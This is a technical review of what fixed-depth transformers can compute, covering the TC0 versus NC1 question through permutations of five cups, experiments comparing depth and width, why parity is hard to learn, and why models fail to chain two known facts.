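### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. One instruction swaps the first two cups, and another moves the first cup to the end. Swapping and then moving gives ACDEB, but moving and then swapping gives CBDEA. Because the order of the instructions matters, a network can't compute the final arrangement by counting how often each instruction appears.

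Each instruction is a permutation of five items, and composing a long list of them is a task in the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. NC1 contains every task in TC0, and the standard conjecture, written TC0 ≠ NC1, is that it also contains tasks outside TC0.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five items is NC1-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NC1. His proof expresses logic as permutations, or shuffles, of the items. For "P and Q", it uses two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and performs *a*, then *b*, then the reverse of *a*, then the reverse of *b*. It includes *a* and its reverse only if P is true, and *b* and its reverse only if Q is true. If either P or Q is false, any remaining shuffles cancel and the items end up in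 their original order. If both are true, a suitable choice of *a* and *b* leaves the items out of order.

Each shuffle can stand for the result of a smaller formula, so a formula with ten levels becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰ (about a million) shuffles. This doesn't work with four cups, because three levels of nesting always return them to their original order.

If fixed-depth threshold circuits could compose lists of five-item permutations of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the class of problems they solve, TC0, would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can compose these lists at every length.

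### How many layers a real input needs

In practice, the limit may matter only for very long lists. Merging eight permutations in pairs leaves four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A list of 1,024 takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. Each merge is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, because five items have only 120 permutations.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any automaton, including the one for the cups, and can decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected. Liu and colleagues had already shown the result for automata, but their construction could use different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every length by repeating one block of layers more times as the input grows.

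Nobody knows how many layers a trained model would use for each round. At four layers per round, the 32-layer transformers that Allen-Zhu trained could complete eight rounds, enough for 256 permutations. At two, they could complete 16 rounds, enough for 65,536. Liu and colleagues' sequences had 100 symbols, and the longest inputs in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments have a size of 256. For a model with dozens of layers, the theorem gives little reason to expect failure at these lengths.

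Extra width can replace some depth, but the width needed grows quickly. For a list of 1,024 permutations, merging four at a time instead of two would cut the number of rounds from ten to five, but a lookup table for this would need 120⁴ entries, or about 207 million. Merging all 1,024 at once would need 120¹⁰²⁴ entries.

A transformer may reach its depth limit after far fewer steps when chaining facts than when tracking shuffles of five cups. Two such shuffles are small enough to merge into one before the starting order is known. Relations like "the spouse of" and "the performer of" cover millions of names, so merging them in advance would take an enormous table. A model that recalls facts from its weights therefore probably has to look them up one after another, so the number of rounds grows with the number of hops instead of its logarithm.

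### What the limit assumes

Fixed depth limits what a transformer can compute only if its width is also restricted. If width can grow without limit, one position can collect the whole input, and its feed-forward block can look up the answer in a table with an entry for every possible input. The depth limit still holds if width grows only polynomially with input length, because the circuit then still has polynomially many gates.

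What a transformer can compute also depends on its numerical precision. Proofs about TC0 typically allow the number of bits in each stored value to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which means about ten bits for 1,024 tokens and 20 for a million. Attention spread evenly over *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which a model with too few bits can't represent accurately when *n* is large. Altabaa and colleagues note that with a fixed number of bits at every length, softmax transformers fall within AC0, so in theory they can't compute even majority at every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds positional encoding, the way a model represents where each token is, to the factors that affect these results.

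All of these theorems are about a single network that has to work at every input length, so they don't rule out a network that works on every input anyone will ever give it.

### The conjecture after November 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 ≠ NC1. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One is about circuits of depth three, but no title mentions separating TC0 from NC1.

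On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The result shows that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this doesn't carry over to circuits of logic gates. Arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits, so a task that is hard for arithmetic circuits could be easy for Boolean ones.

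The methods in the two new proofs may still help. The natural proofs barrier prevents many standard techniques from proving strong limits even on TC0. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that both proofs end with diagonalization, a much older technique that should avoid this barrier.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, while Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), advises against expecting one soon. Such a proof wouldn't settle the question about transformers, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P and could be equal whether or not P equals NP.

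Known lower bounds on the size of general Boolean circuits are very weak, even though almost all functions need exponentially many gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best bound for an explicitly defined function of *n* input bits is about 3.1*n* gates, or 3.5*n* in a recent preprint.

The conjecture could also be false. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. If TC0 equaled NC1, fixed-depth threshold circuits for the cups would exist. A transformer might still be unable to simulate them, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute.

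### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

TC0 is one of several theories of what transformers can do, and Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them with experiments. Six are about expressivity:

- Star-free assumes that attention picks out exactly one earlier position. Such a network can track the order of events but can't count in cycles, as parity requires.
- AC0 also assumes that attention picks out one position, but lets it look in both directions.
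- TC0 lets attention average over many positions.
- C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs convert directly into transformers. Its programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition, but they can't choose where to look on the basis of content.
- MPC treats positions as machines that exchange limited messages in rounds and do unlimited work in between.
- BAPO asks whether a short summary of the earlier text, plus a few tokens selected from it, is enough to finish the task.

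The seventh, Sensitivity, predicts that transformers will have trouble learning a function when the number of input bits that can flip the answer grows in proportion to the input's length.

The 19 tasks include majority, parity, retrieving items from a list, adding binary numbers, matching nested brackets, following chains of lookups and finding paths in graphs. The researchers classified each task as easy or hard under each theory that applied, and proved new results where the literature had gaps.

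They then ran three kinds of test. For the in-distribution test, they trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, on inputs of a single size between 8 and 256. For the length test, they trained on inputs of size 8–32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings. For the last test, they gave five pretrained language models a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off and input sizes up to 128.

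For most tasks, they adjusted accuracy *a* for the accuracy *b* expected from guessing:

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

A score of 90% counted as success, which means 95% of answers right on a yes-or-no task with even odds. Failures are more informative than successes because the grading was generous. One successful run out of five was enough for the small transformers, and one successful model was enough for the language models.

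The table shows how many predictions matched the results. Sensitivity applies to fewer tasks, so its entries give their own totals. The last row is a baseline, calculated from the same results, for predicting that transformers will fail at every task.

| Theory | In-distribution (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
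| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always predict failure | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best overall, but the baseline beat every theory on language models. Excluding Sensitivity, which covers fewer tasks, four theories beat the baseline on small transformers in-distribution (AC0 and BAPO by a single task), but only C-RASP beat it on longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. Under TC0, a task counts as easy if the theory doesn't rule it out, and 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy.

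Both predictions of failure based on TC0 were about deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, and both held in every test. But lack of depth probably didn't cause these failures, so they are weak evidence for a depth limit. The small transformers failed even on graphs with eight nodes, where a search that doubles its reach each round needs only three rounds.

The theories' errors show what each one leaves out. Small transformers learned majority and generalized to longer strings, so theories in which attention selects only a few positions leave out something real transformers do. C-RASP leaves out something else, because its attention can only take plain averages. Altabaa and colleagues describe a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter *m* for which one ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to *m*. If attention can only take plain averages, the required width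 grows almost as fast as 2ᵐ. A fixed-depth network can therefore need enormous width because of how its attention works, even when the task needs little depth.

### Expressible tasks that training misses

In *k*-hop induction, the network starts at the last symbol of a string, finds the most recent earlier copy of that symbol and moves to the symbol after it. It does this *k* times. In ACBADCB, the last symbol is B. The earlier B is followed by A, so the one-hop answer is A. The earlier copy of that A is followed by C, so the two-hop answer is C.

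Every theory that covers this task, except C-RASP, classifies it as easy for one, two or three hops. Small transformers learned one hop at every size, and five of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding also generalized to longer strings. The transformers learned two hops in-distribution only on strings of eight symbols, and they never learned three. C-RASP correctly predicted the failures on two and three hops, but its explanation can't be right, since it also rules out one hop, which the transformers learned.

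Other failures look more like training problems. On binary addition, the network succeeded only on small inputs, but its accuracy on larger ones rose with more data and varied widely between runs. An expressivity limit wouldn't usually produce that pattern. On another task, the network had to determine whether a particular edge appeared in a list of edges. It failed when training scored only the final answer, but could learn the task when training scored an answer for every edge.

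On bracket matching with one type of bracket and no limit on nesting, the standard small transformer succeeded only up to 64 pairs, even when it was trained on inputs of the tested size. In the length test, a network with no positional encoding trained on at most 32 pairs and succeeded up to 256, but in only one of its five runs. None of the other 26 combinations reached that length. A researcher who had tried only the standard design could easily have mistaken its failure for a limit of transformers in general.

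None of the positional encodings worked on every task. Networks with relative encodings, which represent distances between tokens, generalized on one-hop induction, while sinusoidal encodings worked for retrieving list items. The encoding is part of the architecture, but it affects which solution training finds, so these results don't support the claim that the missing computation is impossible.

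### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the clearest failure of learning. With 65,536 eight-bit training examples, training accuracy across the five runs was only 49.7–59.1%, where guessing gets 50%. A threshold circuit can decide parity in two layers for inputs of any length, so depth can't be the obstacle.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through average sensitivity. For a function *f* of *n* bits, this is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped:

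$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big].$$

A function's average sensitivity is the average number of bits in a random *n*-bit string that would each change the function's answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes parity, so parity's average sensitivity is *n*. Flipping a bit can change the majority only when the vote is nearly tied, and majority's average sensitivity grows like the square root of *n*. For 101 bits, average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

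As a rough illustration, if attention averages over 100 bits, changing the number of ones from 50 to 51 moves the average from 0.50 to 0.51. With 1,000 bits, one extra 1 moves it by only 0.001. To compute parity, later layers have to turn that tiny difference into the opposite answer, whatever the starting average. A network that reacts so strongly to small changes in its input also reacts strongly to small changes in its weights.

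Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum of the loss, where a slight change in the weights ruins the solution. Training is unlikely to find such a minimum. In their experiments, the loss landscape became steeper for parity as inputs grew longer, but didn't change significantly for majority. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the same result in terms of volume, stating that these solutions occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights.

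The argument fits another of Altabaa and colleagues' results. When the answer was the parity of two or three hidden positions, average sensitivity was at most three, and the small transformer learned the task in-distribution, though not reliably. For inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size.

Sensitivity doesn't explain all of these results. When the prompt named the two or three positions instead of keeping them fixed, the network failed, even though the answer still depended on only a few bits. The complete failure on eight-bit parity is also a little surprising, because the theory is about how difficulty grows with length, and eight bits is very short. Some feature of the training setup may have contributed. Altabaa and colleagues say only that sensitivity is probably closest to the right mechanism.

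The same difficulty could affect more useful tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length for multiplication, computing a median and deciding whether a path exists in a graph. Multiplication and computing a median are in TC0, so a fixed-depth circuit can do them. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on four-digit multiplication without written steps, which is consistent with this difficulty because the test covered only one short length.

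A gap with this cause needs a different remedy from one caused by limited depth. Changing the training objective can make a good solution easier to find. Feedback after every symbol may have done this for parity in Liu and colleagues' networks. Having the model write intermediate steps helps in a similar way, because it greatly reduces the steepness that Hahn and Rofin describe.

### Lists that small transformers handle better

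Two of the tasks that language models failed are very simple: finding the item at a given position in a list and computing a majority. The four-layer transformer learned both at every size up to 256. The pretrained language models, answering without reasoning, had some success on short lists but failed on longer ones.

If four layers are enough, a lack of layers can't explain these failures. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the way language models split text into tokens, their training data and the need to learn many tasks at once may contribute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small transformer trained on up to 65,536 examples of one task, while each language model saw three in its prompt. But most tests of commercial models also give only a few examples in the prompt, so the models' failures are poor evidence about what the architecture can express.

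Language models sometimes did better than the small transformer. They could reliably determine whether an edge appeared in a list, which the small transformer had failed to learn from final answers alone. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could reason in writing, it solved most task settings up to size 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and checking whether three chosen bits in a list were all ones. The bracket failures probably came from the answer format, which required listing every symbol that could legally come next at each position.

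## Does adding layers help more than adding width?

Depth limits how many steps a transformer can perform in sequence, but this matters in practice only if real networks need more layers than they have and can learn to use extra ones. Researchers test this by comparing networks with the same number of parameters but different depths and widths.

### Matching models of different depths

Petty and colleagues kept attention and the length of the vectors the same in every model and changed only the feed-forward blocks. A layer has about

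$$M = 2\,d_{\text{model}}\,d_{\text{ff}} + 4\,d_{\text{model}}\,d_{\text{attn}}$$

parameters, where *d*_model is the length of the vectors, *d*_ff the width of the feed-forward block and *d*_attn the size of the attention mechanism. In a layer of standard proportions, *d*_attn equals *d*_model and *d*_ff is four times as large, which gives 12*d*² parameters. Doubling the number of layers leaves only 6*d*² for each. Attention still takes 4*d*², so the feed-forward block shrinks to a quarter of its width. The deeper models therefore also had more attention in total, and some of their advantage could come from that.

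Every model trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text. Extra layers helped the models predict text better, though most of the benefit came from the first few. The best depth was 5 layers for the 41-million-parameter family, 12 for the 134-million family and 24 for the 374-million family. Performance got worse beyond a certain depth, typically once the feed-forward blocks became narrower than the vectors they processed.

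The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four tasks. The first two were COGS and COGS-vf, a variant with the same kinds of sentence but simpler formulas without numbered variables. The third was the standard version of GeoQuery, not the version with longer test examples. The fourth was English passivization, which turns "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into "her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures". A model that relies on word positions instead of grammar might move the wrong words.

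### Early saturation

Deeper models generally did better on all four tasks, but accuracy levelled off at 4–6 layers on COGS and at 2–4 on COGS-vf and GeoQuery. These thresholds were the same in all three families, even though the best depth for predicting text rose from 5 layers to 24. Passivization, the fourth task, had no clear threshold. COGS and COGS-vf test the same grammar, so the difference between them probably comes from the complexity of the formulas the model has to write.

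On COGS and COGS-vf, extra layers helped mainly with familiar words in new grammatical roles, such as "hedgehog" used as an object. Even deep models in the largest family failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Average accuracy therefore plateaued partly because extra layers did little to help with these structures, so the plateau doesn't mean that a few layers were enough for the whole task.

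Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models generalized better only because they were better language models to begin with. They fine-tuned each deeper model from the earlier point in pretraining where it predicted text as well as a shallow model did at the end. On COGS, the deeper 134-million-parameter models still generalized better, up to six layers, despite having seen less text. Deeper models also generalized better when the researchers compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning task's ordinary examples. Both checks used a single run per condition, so they are modest evidence that depth itself helps.

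Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so training time rose roughly in proportion to depth. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could often use shallower models with little loss of accuracy. This was reasonable for these tasks, but none of them systematically varied the number of reasoning steps.

### Longer problems and more layers

If depth is the obstacle, longer chains of reasoning should need more layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that about log₂ *k* + 2 layers are enough for *k*-hop induction, or four layers for four hops and six for 16. Doubling the length of the chain therefore adds one layer to this number.

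Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu (2024) looked for such a pattern in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. They generated school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio. They trained models from scratch to write out solutions to problems that took up to 21 arithmetic operations. They then tested the models on problems that took up to 32 operations and whose solutions followed templates that never appeared in training.

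The table gives accuracy for five models of similar size. The gap is the difference in accuracy between problems at the longest training length and problems with 32 operations.

| Layers | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% | 44.4 points |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| 12 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 88.0% | 11.8 points |
| 16 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 10.2 points |
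| 20 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.9% | 8.9 points |

Adding layers beyond eight barely improved accuracy on problems with 21 operations. On problems with 32 operations, accuracy kept rising up to 20 layers, although most of the improvement came between four and eight. Adding width helped less than adding layers. A 20-layer model scored 87.4% on the longest problems with about half as many parameters as the wider four-layer model.

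Depth mattered even when the models wrote out their working. The training solutions included only the necessary steps, so a model had to work out which quantities it needed before it wrote anything. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this information from each layer. In lower layers, the classifiers found needed quantities close to the one in the question, and in higher layers they found those further back in the chain. The researchers caution that one layer may perform several steps, and that models would need less depth if the solutions also wrote out the planning.

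Depth also mattered for recalling chains of facts from memory. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that the number of layers needed grows linearly as the number of hops rises from two to four. In a trained four-hop model, each successive bridge entity appeared in a higher layer. The amount of training data needed also grew with the number of hops. In the larger of two invented worlds, three-hop questions needed ten times as many training questions as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions needed 100 times as many. When the first two hops could each use only one relation, the model learned four hops with no increase in training questions. The data requirement therefore depended more on the number of possible combinations than on the length of the chain.

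Width can replace depth on some tasks. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can distinguish one large cycle from two smaller ones if its width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. At that width, one position can hold the graph's whole list of connections. In experiments with limited parameter counts, wide, shallow models matched deep ones on some graph tasks and ran much faster. Other tasks, such as counting certain patterns in a graph, require width to grow faster than the number of nodes.

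### New computation or smaller steps

A model can have enough layers without using them to build on earlier results. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The total tends to grow from layer to layer, so the outputs of later layers change it proportionally less. Larger weights in those layers could compensate, but weight decay penalizes them.

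Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring the effect on later computations. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected the prediction of the current token but barely affected the processing of later ones. The upper layers seemed to refine the next word's probabilities, with little sign that they produced intermediate results for later use.

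Csordás and colleagues found that the model didn't rely more on higher layers for questions with more hops or for harder competition mathematics, though they used only 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion version. Layers at the same relative height matched best, so a layer halfway up the small model corresponded to one halfway up the large model. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. However, the maps weren't perfect, and what they failed to predict could include new computation.

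Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found more mixed evidence on whether models use more layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues had averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide extra computation on individual tokens. Curth and colleagues instead tested models on family stories with two to ten relationships and one-word answers such as "grandson". When they read off provisional answers from each layer, four of the larger models reached plausible answers to easier questions several layers earlier than to harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Fine-tuning on the task made the pattern clearer, especially when the researchers didn't try to preserve the model's general language ability.

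Training therefore seems to affect how much of its depth a transformer uses. Csordás and colleagues also trained standard transformers from scratch on mathematics, and these did use higher layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama on the same kind of data mostly didn't have this effect. The training objective mattered too. On problems with longer multiplications and divisions than those in training, accuracy was 48% when the model learned to predict only the answers and 41% when it also had to predict the questions.

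Loss on ordinary text fits the idea that layers mostly repeat similar work. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla experiments with separate terms for width *m*, depth *ℓ* and data *D*:

$$\text{loss} = E + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}.$$

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The depth exponent *b* was estimated at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Averaging across layers would produce this pattern. If every layer makes a similar estimate with an independent error, the error of the average shrinks like 1/√*ℓ*. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of that error, so the depth-dependent part shrinks like 1/*ℓ*.

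Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve, and that groups of similar layers could still perform different functions. Their result is also about the average loss across text. Mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny part of most training data, so depth could matter a great deal for long problems while barely changing that average.

### When extra layers train poorly

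By 2026, several teams had again tested the tradeoff between depth and width in pretraining. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which covers ten designs with the learning rate tuned for each. *Loopback Transformer* (2026), *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *The Depth Delusion* (2026) report smaller comparisons. The table covers only standard transformers. Lower loss is better.

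| Source | Parameters | Layers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 400 million | 16 to 32 | Best at 16, with loss 0.023 higher at 32 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 374 million | 16 to 64 | Best at 24, with loss 0.076 higher at 64 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 778 million | 16 to 64 | Best at 24, with loss 0.035 higher at 64 |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 1.01 billion, excluding embeddings | 9 and 36 | 36 better |
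| *The Depth Delusion* | About 7 billion | 32 and 64 | 32 better, by 0.12 |

Very shallow and very deep models both do badly, which agrees with Petty and colleagues' results on predicting text. Studies differ on how the best ratio of depth to width changes with size. *The Depth Delusion* recommends increasing width 2.2 times and depth only 1.3 times for every tenfold increase in computation, while Liu and colleagues' fit implies that the two should grow roughly in proportion.

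At extreme depths, training is more obviously the problem. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), networks with the usual placement of normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result came from one run. Networks with an older placement failed to train at 192 layers and beyond. With a new way of connecting layers, networks kept improving almost to 512, so the decline wasn't an unavoidable result of depth.

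Wang and colleagues also found that, at a fixed model size, the effect of adding layers depends on how the layers are connected. When they increased depth from 16 to 32 layers, loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 in the standard design. It fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, which maintain several running totals instead of one, and from 2.751 to 2.718 with Full AttnRes, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers. With both of these designs, loss was still falling at 70 layers.

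The later layers also depended more on one another in models with hyper-connections or Full AttnRes. In the 32-layer standard model, removing a later layer substantially changed the output of a layer above it in only about 1% of pairs, compared with 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with Full AttnRes. Swapping two later layers also did more damage in these two designs, which suggests that their layers had more specialized roles.

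In Petty and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of adding layers may have levelled off early because the tasks needed few steps. These results suggest another possible reason, which is that standard connections made the extra layers hard to use. Wang and colleagues measured loss on general text, code, science and mathematics, not accuracy on new combinations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the COGS experiment with the newer connections would test this directly, particularly on the nested sentences where extra layers had not helped.

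The newer designs have not removed every obstacle to depth. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 use related connections, but the two variants closest to theirs did best at 20 and 24 layers in Wang and colleagues' tests. At 1.6 billion parameters, depth gave no clear benefit with hyper-connections, perhaps because they need more careful tuning, but it still helped with Full AttnRes. Even when depth helps, it requires more computation and memory. Going from 16 to 70 layers at about 400 million parameters raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token prompt from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens.

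## Why do models that know two facts fail to combine them?

Suppose an eight-layer transformer has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in a single forward pass. It identifies the performer as John Lennon at layer 5, but it stores the fact about his spouse in layer 3. It can answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" because his name is in the input and reaches layer 3. It can't answer the chained question because the forward pass is already past layer 3 when it identifies Lennon. If facts are stored in particular layers like this, a fact that comes first in some chains and second in others needs two copies, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers.

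### Facts that never appear in a chain

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied when a transformer acquires the second copy, using 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data stated every fact on its own. It also used 95% of the facts (chained facts) in two-hop questions, with about seven such questions per fact. The remaining 5% (isolated facts) did not appear in any two-hop training question.

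An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations of chained facts was still at most 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, an example of grokking. But it had still not learned to combine isolated facts after 2 million steps. Larger models learned in fewer steps but also failed to combine isolated facts.

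The trained network represented the bridge entity, which links the two facts, at layer 5 and looked up the second fact in the layers above. It also represented the bridge entity for isolated facts, so the first hop worked and the second failed, as expected if the network can retrieve a fact only at the layers where it is stored.

The reason resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking. With 7.2 chained questions per fact, a network that memorizes every answer stores 8.2 items per fact, while one that keeps two copies of each fact stores at most two. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less. But a second copy of an isolated fact wouldn't improve any training answer, so training doesn't favour forming one. Adding entities increases the storage needed for both solutions by the same proportion, which would explain why the speed of generalization depended on the ratio of chained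 questions to facts and not on the size of the dataset.

A second task provides the best evidence that order is the problem. The same kind of network could compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, even using facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The network can look up both facts at the same time in its lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

Johnston and colleagues also found signs of two copies of each fact when they estimated how much information their models stored. With 17 relations per person, memorizing every chained answer separately would take about 17 times as much information as storing each fact once. The estimates best fit two copies of each fact when the models answered directly, and were closer to one copy when the models used a chain of thought. The method is rough because it assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, while similar models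 stored only about 1.6 for single facts. Attempts to read the bridge entity from the activations also failed, even in models that generalized.

### Which combinations fail

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses nearly the same data but tests all four combinations of chained and isolated facts. The last two columns of the table are for networks whose lower and upper halves share weights. The real facts come from Wikidata, a public database.

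| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Shared weights | Shared weights, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Chained | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Chained | Isolated | About 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | About 0% | 84% | 66% |

The standard network succeeded when the second fact had appeared in training chains and failed when it hadn't, even after 3.5 million steps. Whether the first fact had appeared in them mattered much less. But Johnston and colleagues' models also failed when the first fact had never come first in a training chain. The reason for this difference is unclear.

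A patching experiment shows how the network handles an isolated first fact. In terms of the Lennon example, the experiment replaced the layer-5 vector for Lennon in "the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'" with the one from "the author of *In His Own Write*". If the network still answers Ono, it represents Lennon the same way for both descriptions. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. The answer began to stay correct for descriptions from chained facts as accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose, and later for descriptions from isolated facts as accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact rose. The network had learned to treat equivalent descriptions as interchangeable, much like Chang and colleagues' networks.

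The second hop fails because training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to pass on an answer that the lower layers have found. For single-fact questions, accuracy collapsed when attention from the final position to the entity was blocked in the lower layers, but hardly changed when it was blocked in layers 6–8. For chained questions, blocking attention to the bridge entity in layers 6–8 reduced accuracy almost to zero. A linear map also predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for chained questions.

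### Two repairs

One repair was to train the upper layers to do the second lookup. For the isolated facts, the researchers fed these layers pairs of layer-5 vectors, such as those for Lennon and "spouse", with Ono as the target. They did not show the network any chained question that used these facts. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that had failed.

The other repair was to give the first four layers and the last four the same weights, so that a lookup learned in the lower half is also available in the upper half. Wang and colleagues had found that this helped with isolated facts, but slowly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the much better results in the table, but also cites a lower score of about 60% for two isolated facts. Deeper networks with shared weights did better than shallow ones.

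Sharing weights also gives the two halves a common format. In the standard network, the vector for a bridge entity at layer 5 of a chained question had a cosine similarity of about zero to the vector at layer 1 when the entity's name was in the input. With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

To test whether a second copy of the facts was enough, the researchers kept the weights separate and trained the upper half on all the single facts in the input's format. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was. Training the two halves separately on single facts raised that 6% to only 25%, so sharing weights evidently does more than supply a second copy.

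*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a different account of the long delay before networks with shared weights generalize. It reports that the route for combining facts exists before grokking, and that later training fits memorized facts into it.

### Invented facts and natural facts

Researchers trained all of these small networks from scratch, mostly on artificial facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports similar tests on four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The study fine-tuned them on invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. The training data also included questions that chained two such facts together for 450 couples, and the models were tested on chained questions about 243 other couples. They could recall the single facts, and they did well on the chained questions when they could write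 out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance.

The researchers then taught Llama 3 invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". To name the creator of her favourite language, the model had to combine this with a fact from pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala. It got about 20% of such questions right without writing out intermediate steps, clearly above chance. It knew only about 65% of the pretraining facts, so it correctly answered at most about 30% of the questions whose second fact it knew.

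According to the coverage account, the natural fact had an advantage because it had probably already appeared as a second hop in pretraining text, in sentences that describe Scala without naming it. Hay's birthplace had never appeared that way. This matches the results for small networks, which could usually combine two facts when the first was isolated but failed when the second was. The invented fact always came first in the mixed chains, so the researchers didn't test the account's prediction that a natural first fact followed by an invented second one would fail.

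The 20% is some evidence for the algorithm account, since no training text linked Nadia to Odersky. But a general procedure for chaining facts should work on any two facts that a model can recall, and GPT-4o did no better than the smaller models when both facts were invented.

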